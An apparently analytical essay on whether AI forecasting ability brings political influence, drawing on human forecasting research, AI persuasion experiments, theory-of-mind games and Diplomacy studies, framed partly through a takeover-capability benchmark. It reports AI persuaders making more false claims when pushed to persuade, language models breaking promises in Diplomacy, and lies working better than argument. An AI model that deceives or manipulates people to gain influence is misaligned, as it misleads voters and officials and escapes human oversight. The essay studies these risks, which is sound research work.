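Swedish mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man on intelligence and 0.70 above him on leadership. Members of parliament scored 0.84 above him on intelligence. Average scores rose with each step from candidate to councillor to mayor to member of parliament. Family background explains only a little of this. On intelligence, the gap between elected politicians and their brothers was 70% as large as the gap between the politicians and the population, and on leadership it was 78% as large. Mayors have real power in Sweden. Municipalities spend about a quarter of the country's GDP, and many people consider a mayor more influential than an ordinary member of parliament.

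The most intelligent people aren't always the most powerful, however. Doctors had the highest intelligence scores of the groups that Dal Bó and colleagues compared. Academic economists and political scientists came next, scoring higher on average than mayors and members of parliament, but army psychologists rated them among the least suited to leading others. The intelligence and leadership ratings are less independent than they look, because the psychologists saw each man's intelligence score before interviewing him and interviewed only men with middling scores or better.

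### Where the two lists overlap

Intelligence correlates with accurate forecasting in the tournament and with holding political office in Sweden, but this is little evidence that accurate forecasters tend to be influential. If two traits each correlate 0.3 with intelligence, their correlation with each other can be anything from −0.82 to 1. Finding the actual correlation requires measuring both traits in the same people, and the mayors in Dal Bó's study did not take a forecasting test.

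If intelligence were the only connection between influence and forecasting accuracy, influential people would be only slightly more accurate than average. The members of parliament were 0.84 standard deviations above average in intelligence. Given the tournament's correlation of 0.22 between intelligence and accuracy, they would be about 0.18 standard deviations above average in accuracy.

Other traits that make forecasters accurate can make them less influential. A forecaster is right to go from 70% to 40% in a week if the news has changed, but a party leader who wavers as much over a promise will find it harder to get allies to rely on the next one. Calibration also requires people to admit doubt, and the research on status suggests that groups give more credit to those who don't. Knowledge of politics should help with both forecasting and influence, but campaign professionals were no better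 than the public at predicting which messages would persuade. People can evidently work in politics for years without learning to foresee the effects of what they do.

### Paying forecasters to persuade

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament studied forecasting skill and influence together. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimate risks to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other sources, then discuss the estimates in teams and revise them. In the call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers asked teams to write explanations that would persuade others to change their views in the right direction. They paid bonuses to people who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

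The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The median expert's final estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 6%, and the median superforecaster's was 1%. For a catastrophe by 2100 that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 20% and 9%.

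Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. They write that this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already believe, and do so more freely when no result will soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was, which makes it harder to persuade others.

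Some participants blamed the format. One described, in a comment on the announcement, a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that comment threads were adequate and had wanted to set up calls. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

A follow-up makes the format a less likely explanation. The Institute brought together 22 people with sharply opposed views on AI. The worried group put the risk at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand one another's arguments, but still converged very little. The researchers also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might bring the groups together. By the participants' own estimates,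 the best of these would close the 25-point gap by about one point on average. Karger thinks the groups differ in their long-run expectations and their general view of how the world works.

The superforecasters had a reputation for accuracy, but they and the experts were about equally accurate on the 38 tournament questions that have since resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The superforecasters' failure to persuade the experts is therefore not proof that accuracy fails to persuade. The result would count more heavily against the argument from forecasting to influence if the superforecasters had been far more accurate.

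The experts also had good reason not to be persuaded by the superforecasters on AI. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to the results that AI systems later achieved on four tests of ability, while experts gave 24.6%. One of those results was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, to which superforecasters had given 2.3%. The Institute found no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and views on the long-term risks, so a participant who wanted to defer to the best forecasters would not have known whether to raise or lower their own estimates of those risks.

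The tournament shows that a good record and a cash incentive aren't enough to change minds by written argument when the answer is decades away. A good record might be more persuasive on a question that resolves next month. A forecaster trying to influence a slow constitutional reform or an arms treaty would face conditions closer to the tournament's.

### Narrow samples

The forecasters in these studies were unusual. The Good Judgment Project required a bachelor's degree, and its forecasters did about as well on a short reasoning test as MIT students. Narrow samples weaken correlations, an effect called range restriction. The following made-up example ranks eight people from 1 to 8, with 8 the best, in reasoning and in forecasting accuracy.

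| Person | Reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 7 |
| F | 6 | 5 |
| G | 7 | 8 |
| H | 8 | 6 |

Across all eight, the correlation between reasoning and accuracy is 0.83. If a tournament admits only the top four reasoners, E to H, the correlation among them is exactly zero. A researcher who saw only these four would conclude that reasoning has nothing to do with accuracy, even though these four reason better than the ones the tournament excluded.

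The observed correlation of 0.22 between intelligence and forecasting accuracy is probably too low, because intelligence likely varied less among the forecasters than it does in the general population. If it varied two-thirds as much, the standard correction raises the correlation to 0.32. The members of parliament would then be about 0.27 standard deviations above average in accuracy, if intelligence were the only link between holding office and accuracy. A randomly chosen member would out-forecast a randomly chosen man about 58% of the time, so the connection isn't strong even after the correction.

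Range restriction also limits what we can conclude from the scarcity of superforecasters in high office. Few of them seem to seek it, and we can't observe how well someone who never runs would have done. Keeping up with dozens of forecasting questions takes time that an ambitious councillor spends at party meetings. Two skills that compete for time can look unrelated, or even opposed, although each would help with the other. To test this, researchers could give a forecasting test to everyone entering local politics and check ten years later whether the better forecasters had risen further, after controlling for intelligence, money and family connections.

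For AI systems, the relevant correlation depends on which models are compared. Comparing the best models of 2026 with those of 2023 is roughly like comparing people across the whole range from A to H, and a large difference in forecasting might well go with a large difference in other abilities. But ranking this year's leading models, which differ by a few points of Brier score, is like comparing only E to H. A safety tester could learn very little about influence from such a ranking, even if the correlation across all models were high.

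### From people to AI systems

The findings about audiences are the most likely to apply to AI systems, because the voters and ministers whom an AI system might influence are still human. If people give status to a confident colleague without checking the colleague's record, they may do the same for a confident machine. They may also resist an AI system's arguments about the distant future as stubbornly as the experts and superforecasters resisted each other's.

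In Tetlock's data, fame and accuracy are negatively correlated, partly because the same temperament shapes how a person thinks and how they talk. A language model's writing style doesn't have to match its reasoning, so it can estimate a 70% chance of victory and then, on request, write a speech that treats victory as certain. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that an accurate AI system would fail to win an audience.

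Of the evidence about people, the part about careers is the least likely to apply to AI systems. In Sweden, people enter politics by joining a local party, and most council members serve in their spare time for little pay. Who advances depends on who wants the job, what else they could earn and whom the party prefers. A company that deploys an AI system as a ministerial adviser bypasses this process. The same system can also forecast for one user while drafting speeches for another, so it doesn't have to choose between the two as a person with limited spare time might.

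In one respect, a person's forecasting score is better evidence of capacity for political influence than an AI system's. A person who returns to a question every week for two years shows persistence and a strong interest in politics, and both would be useful in a campaign. A developer can get the same updating from an AI system by scheduling it to run every morning, which will improve its Brier score but change nothing else about the system. The largest correlation in the Good Judgment data, the 0.49 for updating, therefore reflects a trait that may help people gain influence but that an AI system doesn't need in order to update often.

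## Whether better forecasters are better persuaders

The argument from forecasting to influence also requires that a system able to foresee the effects of its actions can persuade and outmanoeuvre people. Persuasion is easier to test, because researchers can have a language model talk to thousands of people about an issue such as tuition fees and then ask what they think, but can't stage large numbers of coalition crises to see whether it outmanoeuvres anyone.

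In a typical persuasion experiment, participants first say how much they agree with a policy. A computer then randomly assigns them to a treatment or control group. The treatment group chats with an AI system that argues for the policy, while the control group chats about something unrelated or watches an unrelated video. Afterward, everyone rates the policy again. If 60% of the treatment group and 45% of the control group now support it, the persuasive effect is 15 percentage points.

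Such an effect is an estimate of M, Dahl's measure of power, averaged over the participants. Persuasion experiments therefore measure influence far more directly than forecasting tournaments, but only influence over strangers through conversation. Some researchers measure agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 instead of with a yes-or-no answer, so a one-point effect is a one-point change in average agreement.

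### What makes a language model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions, so their results show which of these most affects persuasion.

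Training a model with ten times as much computing power raised agreement by 1.59 points. Larger models usually contain more knowledge, so this change is also the most likely to improve forecasts. But changes in post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on a large body of text, often had larger effects. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because of post-training, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%.

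Instructions raised models' persuasiveness by up to 27%. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people's views by 8.3 points, while models told to pack the conversation with facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Anyone can write that instruction in a minute, and it doesn't change the model's ability to forecast, yet it increases persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in computing power would.

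One of the post-training methods does depend on prediction. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 past conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person would change their mind. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one the predictor rated highest. Like a planner, the system listed possible actions, predicted the result of each and chose the best. The method added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of freely downloadable Llama models. The smallest rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for choosing among them to help much.

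This is the best evidence that foresight can improve persuasion. The predictions are of the right kind because the model wrote its drafts from the conversation alone, so no hidden cause could affect both the reply and the listener, as the difficulty of the race did in the attack ad example. But the predictor learned from tens of thousands of political arguments with known results, and nobody has shown that a system good at forecasting elections or oil prices would have the same skill. Researchers could test this by using models with different tournament scores as the predictor and checking whether the better forecasters pick replies that change people's views more.

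Predicting how a particular listener will react seems to matter less. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age and party. This information added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. It should have helped much more if persuasion depended mainly on anticipating each person's reaction.

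### Against advertisements, debaters and canvassers

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign advertising in two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models. In the first, chatbots argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. They raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 points for a video of a human advocate. Chatbots that argued against a $15 federal minimum wage shifted opinion by 13.6 points. A human advertisement from an earlier experiment shifted it by about 5.9 points, adjusted for differences between the participants.

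However, the chatbots had more time than the video, which lasted a minute at most. They wrote 614 words in a typical conversation and could answer objections. A campaign can use the comparison to decide which to buy, but the result doesn't show that the models are more skilful than the people who make advertisements.

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI persuaders in the same chat window. The humans included canvassers from a British fundraising firm and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. All the effects below are in points of agreement, relative to a chat about a non-political topic.

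| Persuaders | Effect |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | 13 to 14 |

The researchers modelled their persuasion tournament on the forecasting tournaments that identified superforecasters. Over four rounds, 1,154 people competed to change strangers' minds, and roughly the best tenth went on to the main experiment. They outperformed randomly recruited persuaders by 2.5 points, though they also had more practice and much larger prizes. Within each group, individuals differed little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. So even if forecasting accuracy and persuasiveness were perfectly correlated among people, a forecaster two standard deviations above average would move listeners only 1.4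 points further than an average one.

Most of the AI systems' lead came from writing more and faster. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it lost 4.2 points and did no better than the coached debaters. These limits didn't change what the model knew or could foresee. A model with fewer words may have less room to use its foresight, but if so, we can't judge from a forecasting score how persuasive a system will be until we know how much it will be able to write.

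### Two tasks with different rewards

A forecaster does best in a tournament by stating the right probability, while a persuader gains by moving the listener, whether or not the stated probability is right. Suppose a housing bill has a 30% chance of lowering rents. A forecaster who says 90% can expect a bad Brier score, but a campaigner for the bill who says 90% will probably win more support than one who says 30%, at least until the bill's effect on rents is known.

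The conversations in the experiments fit this pattern to some extent. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 4,790 of them and found that people changed their views less when the chatbot admitted uncertainty or acknowledged trade-offs, as a good forecaster often should. This is only a correlation, and chatbots may hedge more with stubborn listeners.

The evidence on false claims is stronger because Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the models' instructions at random in their 2025 experiments. Overall, 81% of the models' factual claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence lowered the accurate share of its claims from 78% to 62%. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's share from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Choosing replies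 by predicted belief change also lowered the Llama models' accuracy by about two percentage points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people 15.9 points and that 30% of its claims would be false, compared with 9.4 points and 16% for the average combination.

The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the contest with the debaters, true and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and listeners were almost completely unable to tell which persuaders were making things up. A persuader therefore has little reason to be accurate in a single conversation with a stranger. But a minister who consults the same system every week can check its old advice against events, so accuracy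 might make the system more persuasive.

A persuasive model can also be a good forecaster, since the same model can do both jobs under different instructions. But the different rewards explain how a developer could improve one skill without improving the other, or even while making the other worse.

There are also reasons to expect better forecasters to be better persuaders. A model that knows how rent control has worked in other cities can use that knowledge to forecast the effects of a new rent control law and to argue for it. A model that can predict which objection a tenant will raise can answer it in advance. Both skills may also reflect general ability. If so, models that forecast better should usually persuade better, and comparing the same models' results on both tasks would give a rough check.

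### The same models on both tasks

In their second experiment, in November 2025, Chen and colleagues had four models argue against each participant's view on immigration or the minimum wage. All four also appear on Metaculus's leaderboard *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, where higher scores are better. The leaderboard compares models more fairly than a tournament won by elaborate systems, because it ranks Metaculus's own simple bots, which differ mainly in the model they use. The persuasive effects below are in percentage points. The "plain" prompt told the model only to persuade, and the "information" prompt told it to rely on facts.

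| Model | Persuasion, overall | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Forecasting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 (Pro on the leaderboard) | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 18.0 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 9.9 |

xAI's Grok 4 ranked last in both overall persuasion and forecasting. Anthropic's Claude ranked first in persuasion and third in forecasting, while Google's Gemini ranked third in persuasion and first in forecasting. The rank correlation between persuasion and forecasting is 0.2, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders).

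That figure depends heavily on the settings. GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. The rank correlation between persuasion and forecasting is 0.4 using only the plain prompt and −0.6 using only the information prompt. The forecasting order isn't stable either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 14.9 when it reasons at length before answering, which puts it ahead of GPT-5. When Metaculus compared its bots on the questions from its spring 2026 tournament, the most and least persuasive models overall scored almost the same, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 6.20 without the extra reasoning and Grok 4 at 6.17.

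Among the models in the first persuasion experiment, Claude was again the most persuasive and Grok usually the least, although Grok 4 did slightly better than GPT-4.1 on the minimum wage. Forecasting scores for the three models other than Grok are available on TakeOverBench, a website that tracks AI capabilities that might help a system take over. Its page *Political strategy* uses ForecastBench results to measure that capability, while acknowledging that ForecastBench doesn't measure political strategy directly and is merely the best option available. On its scale, where the best forecaster scores 100%, GPT-4.1 scores 10%, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 8%, in runs that gave each model the market price. Claude was the most persuasive of the three and GPT-4.1 the least, so the rank correlation between forecasting and persuasion is −0.5. However, the forecasting scores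 span only two percentage points, so this correlation is not evidence for or against a link.

xAI's systems ranked near the top of ForecastBench in July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, while Grok 4 persuaded least of the chatbots Chen and colleagues tested. This doesn't show that forecasting and persuasion are opposed skills, because the systems were different. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe an earlier xAI entry that had already outranked ForecastBench's own runs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was a preview of Grok 4.20 that could search the web and run code, and xAI averaged eight of its forecasts for each question.

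Grok 4.20 took part in the contest with the debaters and canvassers. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 were the strongest persuaders, ahead of the models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, but Chen and colleagues at Yale also found Claude models the most persuasive. The Grok version in this contest is closer to the one that forecast well, and strong forecasting again goes with weaker persuasion, though the chatbot's answers were not averaged over eight attempts as the forecasts were.

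Seven models are too few to show much about whether better forecasters are better persuaders. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings of them would match perfectly one time in 24. With seven models on a common scale, a true correlation of 0.5 would be statistically significant only about one time in five. The seven models also come from four companies, and three are predecessors of others in the group. All were leading models of 2025, so the narrow range of ability among them could hide a strong relationship.

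Over several years, though, models have improved at both persuasion and forecasting. Chen and colleagues report that an earlier study found Claude 3.5 no more persuasive than campaign advertisements, while every model they tested in 2025 was more persuasive. On TakeOverBench's forecasting scale, GPT-4, from 2023, scores 0% and GPT-5 scores 23%. But models have improved at nearly everything, so this doesn't show that forecasting skill makes them persuasive.

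### From opinions to acts

People can agree with a statement in a paid survey without giving anything up, but political influence usually requires them to vote, give money or take a risk. So someone could accept every result above and still doubt that these systems have any political influence.

Experiments on elections come a little closer to measuring votes. In a set that Lin and co-authors published in *Nature* in 2025, 12 models tried to persuade voters in three elections. The models shifted voters' stated preferences between candidates, though these may differ from the votes people cast.

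*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems can influence what people do, not only how they answer surveys. AI systems asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and electoral reform. To sign, people had to go to a separate page, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

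The petition experiments also cast doubt on ranking persuaders by survey answers. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the effect on people's opinion of the petition and the effect on signing was only 0.05. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

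The study had so few conditions that it could have missed a moderate correlation, and the strategies differed little in how many signatures they won. Still, if a model's effect on opinions predicts its effect on signatures so poorly, the comparison of Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and Grok is weak evidence of which of them would get people to act. A forecasting score would then be even weaker evidence, because forecasting involves no listener.

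AI systems also had a large immediate effect on donations. In the last part of the contest with experts, AI systems and professional canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI systems by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another £1, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they donated.

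The persuasive effects also faded over time. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contest with experts, the AI systems' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

For a campaign, this makes reach at least as important as skill. Suppose a chatbot talks to 2% of a million voters and wins over 15% of those it talks to. That is 3,000 people, or about 430 by polling day if the effect fades to a seventh. A weaker chatbot that talks to 4% of voters and wins over 10% of them gets 4,000 at first and about 570 by polling day. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise point out that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than its persuasiveness. Participants in these experiments were paid to stay and talk, but a campaign would have to find most voters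 and keep them interested for ten minutes, which takes money, a popular platform or an existing relationship.

The people with the most power over policy differ even more from the participants in the experiments, who were strangers with no one else to talk to. A member of parliament who votes to bring down her own government may lose her seat, and she will hear from her party's whips and her local supporters before she decides. An AI system would have to compete with them and everyone else who wants her vote.

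## Predicting other players and acting on the prediction

If a party whip learns that a lobbyist is talking to a wavering member of parliament, the whip will call the member too. To win her vote anyway, the lobbyist has to predict what both of them will do and choose a move that works given those predictions. The argument from forecasting to influence relies on the assumption that a system good at predicting will also be good at choosing moves. Researchers can test this with games, because they can see in one setting what a player predicts, what it does and whether it wins.

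### Finding out what someone wants

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game called MindGames, in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals, for instance three policies on AI. Each proposal affects three things, such as development speed, model safety and public trust in the models, so there are nine facts about the proposals' effects. The persuader knows all nine, and the target is missing four. The persuader can reveal facts and ask questions but can't lie.

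The target is a simple program that picks whichever proposal best fits its preferences, given the facts it has. It answers questions truthfully, volunteers nothing and doesn't respond to eloquence. In every game it starts out favouring a proposal the persuader doesn't want, and if it learned all the facts it would switch to another the persuader doesn't want. It chooses the persuader's proposal, A, only if it learns the right two facts.

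In the following example game, the target likes speed, safety and trust. It adds one point for each of these that a proposal would raise and subtracts one for each that the proposal would lower.

| What the persuader has revealed | A | B | C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C, because it keeps its favourite in a tie |
| That, and C makes models less safe | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
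| All four missing facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

In the REVEALED condition, the persuader can see the target's preferences and which facts it already has, so one well-chosen message is enough to win. In the HIDDEN condition, the persuader has to ask the target for this information. Preferences matter because a target that dislikes rapid development, for example, would be less likely to choose A after hearing that A speeds it up.

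When the target's preferences were visible, OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of its games and people won 22%. When the preferences were hidden, people won 29%, 11 percentage points more than o1-preview. The model's win rate was then not significantly higher than the 10% that Moore and colleagues allowed for luck. People asked about everything they needed to know in about 40% of their games, and no language model did so in more than 23%.

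So o1-preview could usually predict the effect of its words once it knew the target's preferences, but it was bad at discovering those preferences. A tournament forecaster can mostly rely on published sources, but a lobbyist has to learn a backbencher's private reasons for wavering from the backbencher or her friends.

### The same game with human targets

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with o3, a later OpenAI model, and then replaced the program with human targets. (Theory of mind is the ability to understand behaviour in terms of what someone believes and wants.) In one experiment, the researchers assigned preferences to the targets and paid them a bonus for choosing well by those preferences. In another, the targets followed their own preferences. The table gives the share of games the persuader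 won.

| Target | Target's preferences | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | revealed | 22% | 65% |
| Program | hidden | 29% | 6% |
| People with assigned preferences | revealed | 35% | 66% |
| People with assigned preferences | hidden | 34% | 51% |
| People with their own preferences | revealed | 54% | 94% |
| People with their own preferences | hidden | 37% | 43% |

Against the program with hidden preferences, o3 did about as well as a persuader who reveals facts at random. A persuader who reveals six random facts wins about 7.5% of the time, and o3 revealed 5.3 facts on average. Human persuaders asked more questions than o3 (6.1 versus 4.7) and revealed fewer facts (2.5).

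o3 persuaded human targets at least as well as the human persuaders did. Its lead was statistically significant only when it could see the target's preferences, and the 94% comes from just 18 games. Moore and colleagues discarded more than half of the games with human targets, mostly because the target's first choice didn't fit the stated preferences.

The human targets weren't simply gullible. With assigned preferences, they almost never chose worse than the program would have with the same information, and in 19% of games they chose better. But they made the persuader's job easier by volunteering what they cared about, so o3 could win half of the hidden games while asking only 0.4 questions per game. They may also have gone along with the persuader when two proposals looked equally good, whereas the program always kept its favourite. When Moore and colleagues worked out what the program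 would have chosen after the same conversations, o3's success in the hidden games fell from 51% to 2%. The human persuaders' success fell from 34% to 2%, so they weren't making much use of careful planning here either.

In these results, skill at prediction and influence do not always occur together. When o3 can see the target program's preferences, it is much better than people at predicting which facts will change the program's choice, but it fails when it has to discover the preferences first. This is evidence against the premise that foresight brings influence. But o3 also persuades people without the planning that the hidden game requires, which is evidence against inferring that a system with limited foresight must have limited influence.

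The hidden game may exaggerate o3's weakness. GPT-4o sorted the persuaders' messages into questions and disclosures and may have misclassified some, and the target's curt, canned replies make the conversation unusual. Still, some people in politics behave more like the program than like a paid volunteer, such as a trade negotiator told to offer no information unless asked or, often, a minister's private secretary.

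### Knowing the next move without using it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish two abilities that tests of theory of mind tend to run together. Literal theory of mind is predicting what another player will do, and they measure it by how often the predictions are right. Functional theory of mind is adapting to what the other player does. They measure it by regret, which is how much the player loses by not making the best responses:

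regret = sum over all rounds of (r* − r)

Here r* is the reward for the best response to the other player and r is the reward actually earned.

Their simplest example is rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that makes the same move 100 times in a row. A win earns 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If that move is rock, the best response is always paper, which earns 1 point per round. Playing each move a third of the time is the safest strategy against a clever opponent, but against this one it earns 0 on average, so the regret is 1 point per round.

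| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2, a language model from Meta, predicted the opponent's next move almost perfectly but played nearly as badly as if it had chosen at random. Even when Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3, a later version, the opponent's next move, its regret was still 0.24 points per round.

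The small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 has the opposite gap: it played almost perfectly, although more than a third of its predictions were wrong. A player can learn that paper keeps winning without forming a view of what the opponent will do. The model played this well only against simple opponents. When an opponent reacted to the model's earlier moves, the model's regret rose to 0.91 points per round.

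A programmer could fix Llama 2's problem with a few lines of code that play whatever move beats the one it predicts. The last column of the table shows how well that would work. The same step turns a predictor into a planner, and it is easy here because the rules determine which move wins. In coalition talks, a party leader who knows that a rival will demand the finance ministry must still decide whether to concede it, offer two smaller ministries or walk out.

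Riemer and colleagues' results are therefore stronger evidence about language models on their own than about models inside a well-designed scaffold. All the models they tested are old, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, repeats the criticism that models do not consistently act on their stated predictions, which it calls the "knowing-doing gap".

### Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is closer to politics. Seven players, each controlling a European power just before the First World War, compete for territories called supply centres. Before each turn they negotiate in private, then all give their orders at the same time. Players need allies because one player's units can support another's attack, but promises aren't binding, so any ally may betray them.

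In 2022, Meta's Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy against people in an online league. It scored more than twice their average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that Cicero predicted every other player's orders from the board and the conversations so far. It then chose its best orders given those predictions and wrote messages to fit the plan.

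Cicero is a good example of prediction leading to strategic success, but it had to predict how people in particular would play. An earlier program that had learned by playing against itself was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy, but it did badly with several human players because it hadn't learned what human allies expect. Cicero's training data came from 125,261 games that people had played online. Nobody has records of that many coalition negotiations, so a system trained the same way to predict party leaders would have far less to learn from.

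After Cicero's success, the *Washington Post* called it "adept at negotiation and trickery". Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (*More Victories, Less Cooperation*, 2024) tested that description in two dozen games with people. They asked players for their planned orders before any messages went out and compared these with the final orders. If Germany planned to move to the North Sea but moved to Sweden after England asked it to, they counted that as persuasion by England. Like Dahl's definition of power, this measure depends on what the other player would otherwise have done.

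Cicero won nearly every game, but it was less persuasive and less deceptive than the human players, who could reliably tell that it was a machine. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, in which only three of the seven could send messages. The most useful kind of message gained a copy about 0.2 supply centres compared with sending random text, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres. These results suggest that Cicero won mainly through tactics, and that where a player starts on the board can matter more than its messages. Copies of Cicero may respond to messages differently from people, though, so talk could still help against human players.

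Cicero was weak at deception partly because its developers made it write messages based on the orders it planned to give, which kept it mostly honest. Its record is therefore a poor guide to how well a system designed to deceive would do.

Meta also built Diplodocus, which plays a version of the game without any messages and could outmanoeuvre people without persuading them. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), expert players describe how it often abandoned areas that people would consider vital and pushed into ones that were easier to defend. One expert disliked the risk but suspected that experienced players could improve their average results by doing the same.

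### Diplomacy with ordinary language models

Cicero needed special training, but the software in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) lets any language model play. Each ranked model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model called Devstral-Small. Models earned points for how long they survived and how many supply centres they held, plus a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, just ahead of the Chinese model Kimi-K2 with 40.6, and the weakest model scored 29.4. The scores correlated at 0.65 with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on chatbots' answers. Much of what the game measures may therefore be general ability.

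Negotiation reduced the tactically stronger model's advantage. Without messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by a statistically significant 3.1 points. With messages, the lead shrank to 0.65 points, which could be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relations with its neighbours kept it from taking their territory. A government with a loyal coalition partner can face the same problem when it would gain from an early election.

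Instructions strongly affected results, as they did in the persuasion experiments. A prompt that urged Devstral-Small to attack and gave examples of useful orders raised its win rate as France from three in ten games to nine in ten.

The four models that Duffy and colleagues tracked often broke their promises, at average rates ranging from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi-K2. Some of this apparent deception is probably incompetence. Promises to support another player's units failed between 66% and 76% of the time, and models often get support orders wrong. Promises of neutrality, which a player can keep by doing nothing, failed only 10% to 30% of the time.

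In a separate test, a model played Turkey and had to win over six hostile powers, all played by a small model, Mistral-Small. Lies and apologies worked better than reasoned argument or appeals to fairness, but even lies succeeded only 11% of the time. Other models, or people, might respond differently.

Research on other games also suggests that deceiving people and detecting deception take different skills. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors sabotage a crew. It cites earlier findings that reasoning models are often good at deceiving but worse at detecting deception. An AI negotiator with those abilities could mislead a rival party and also be misled by it.

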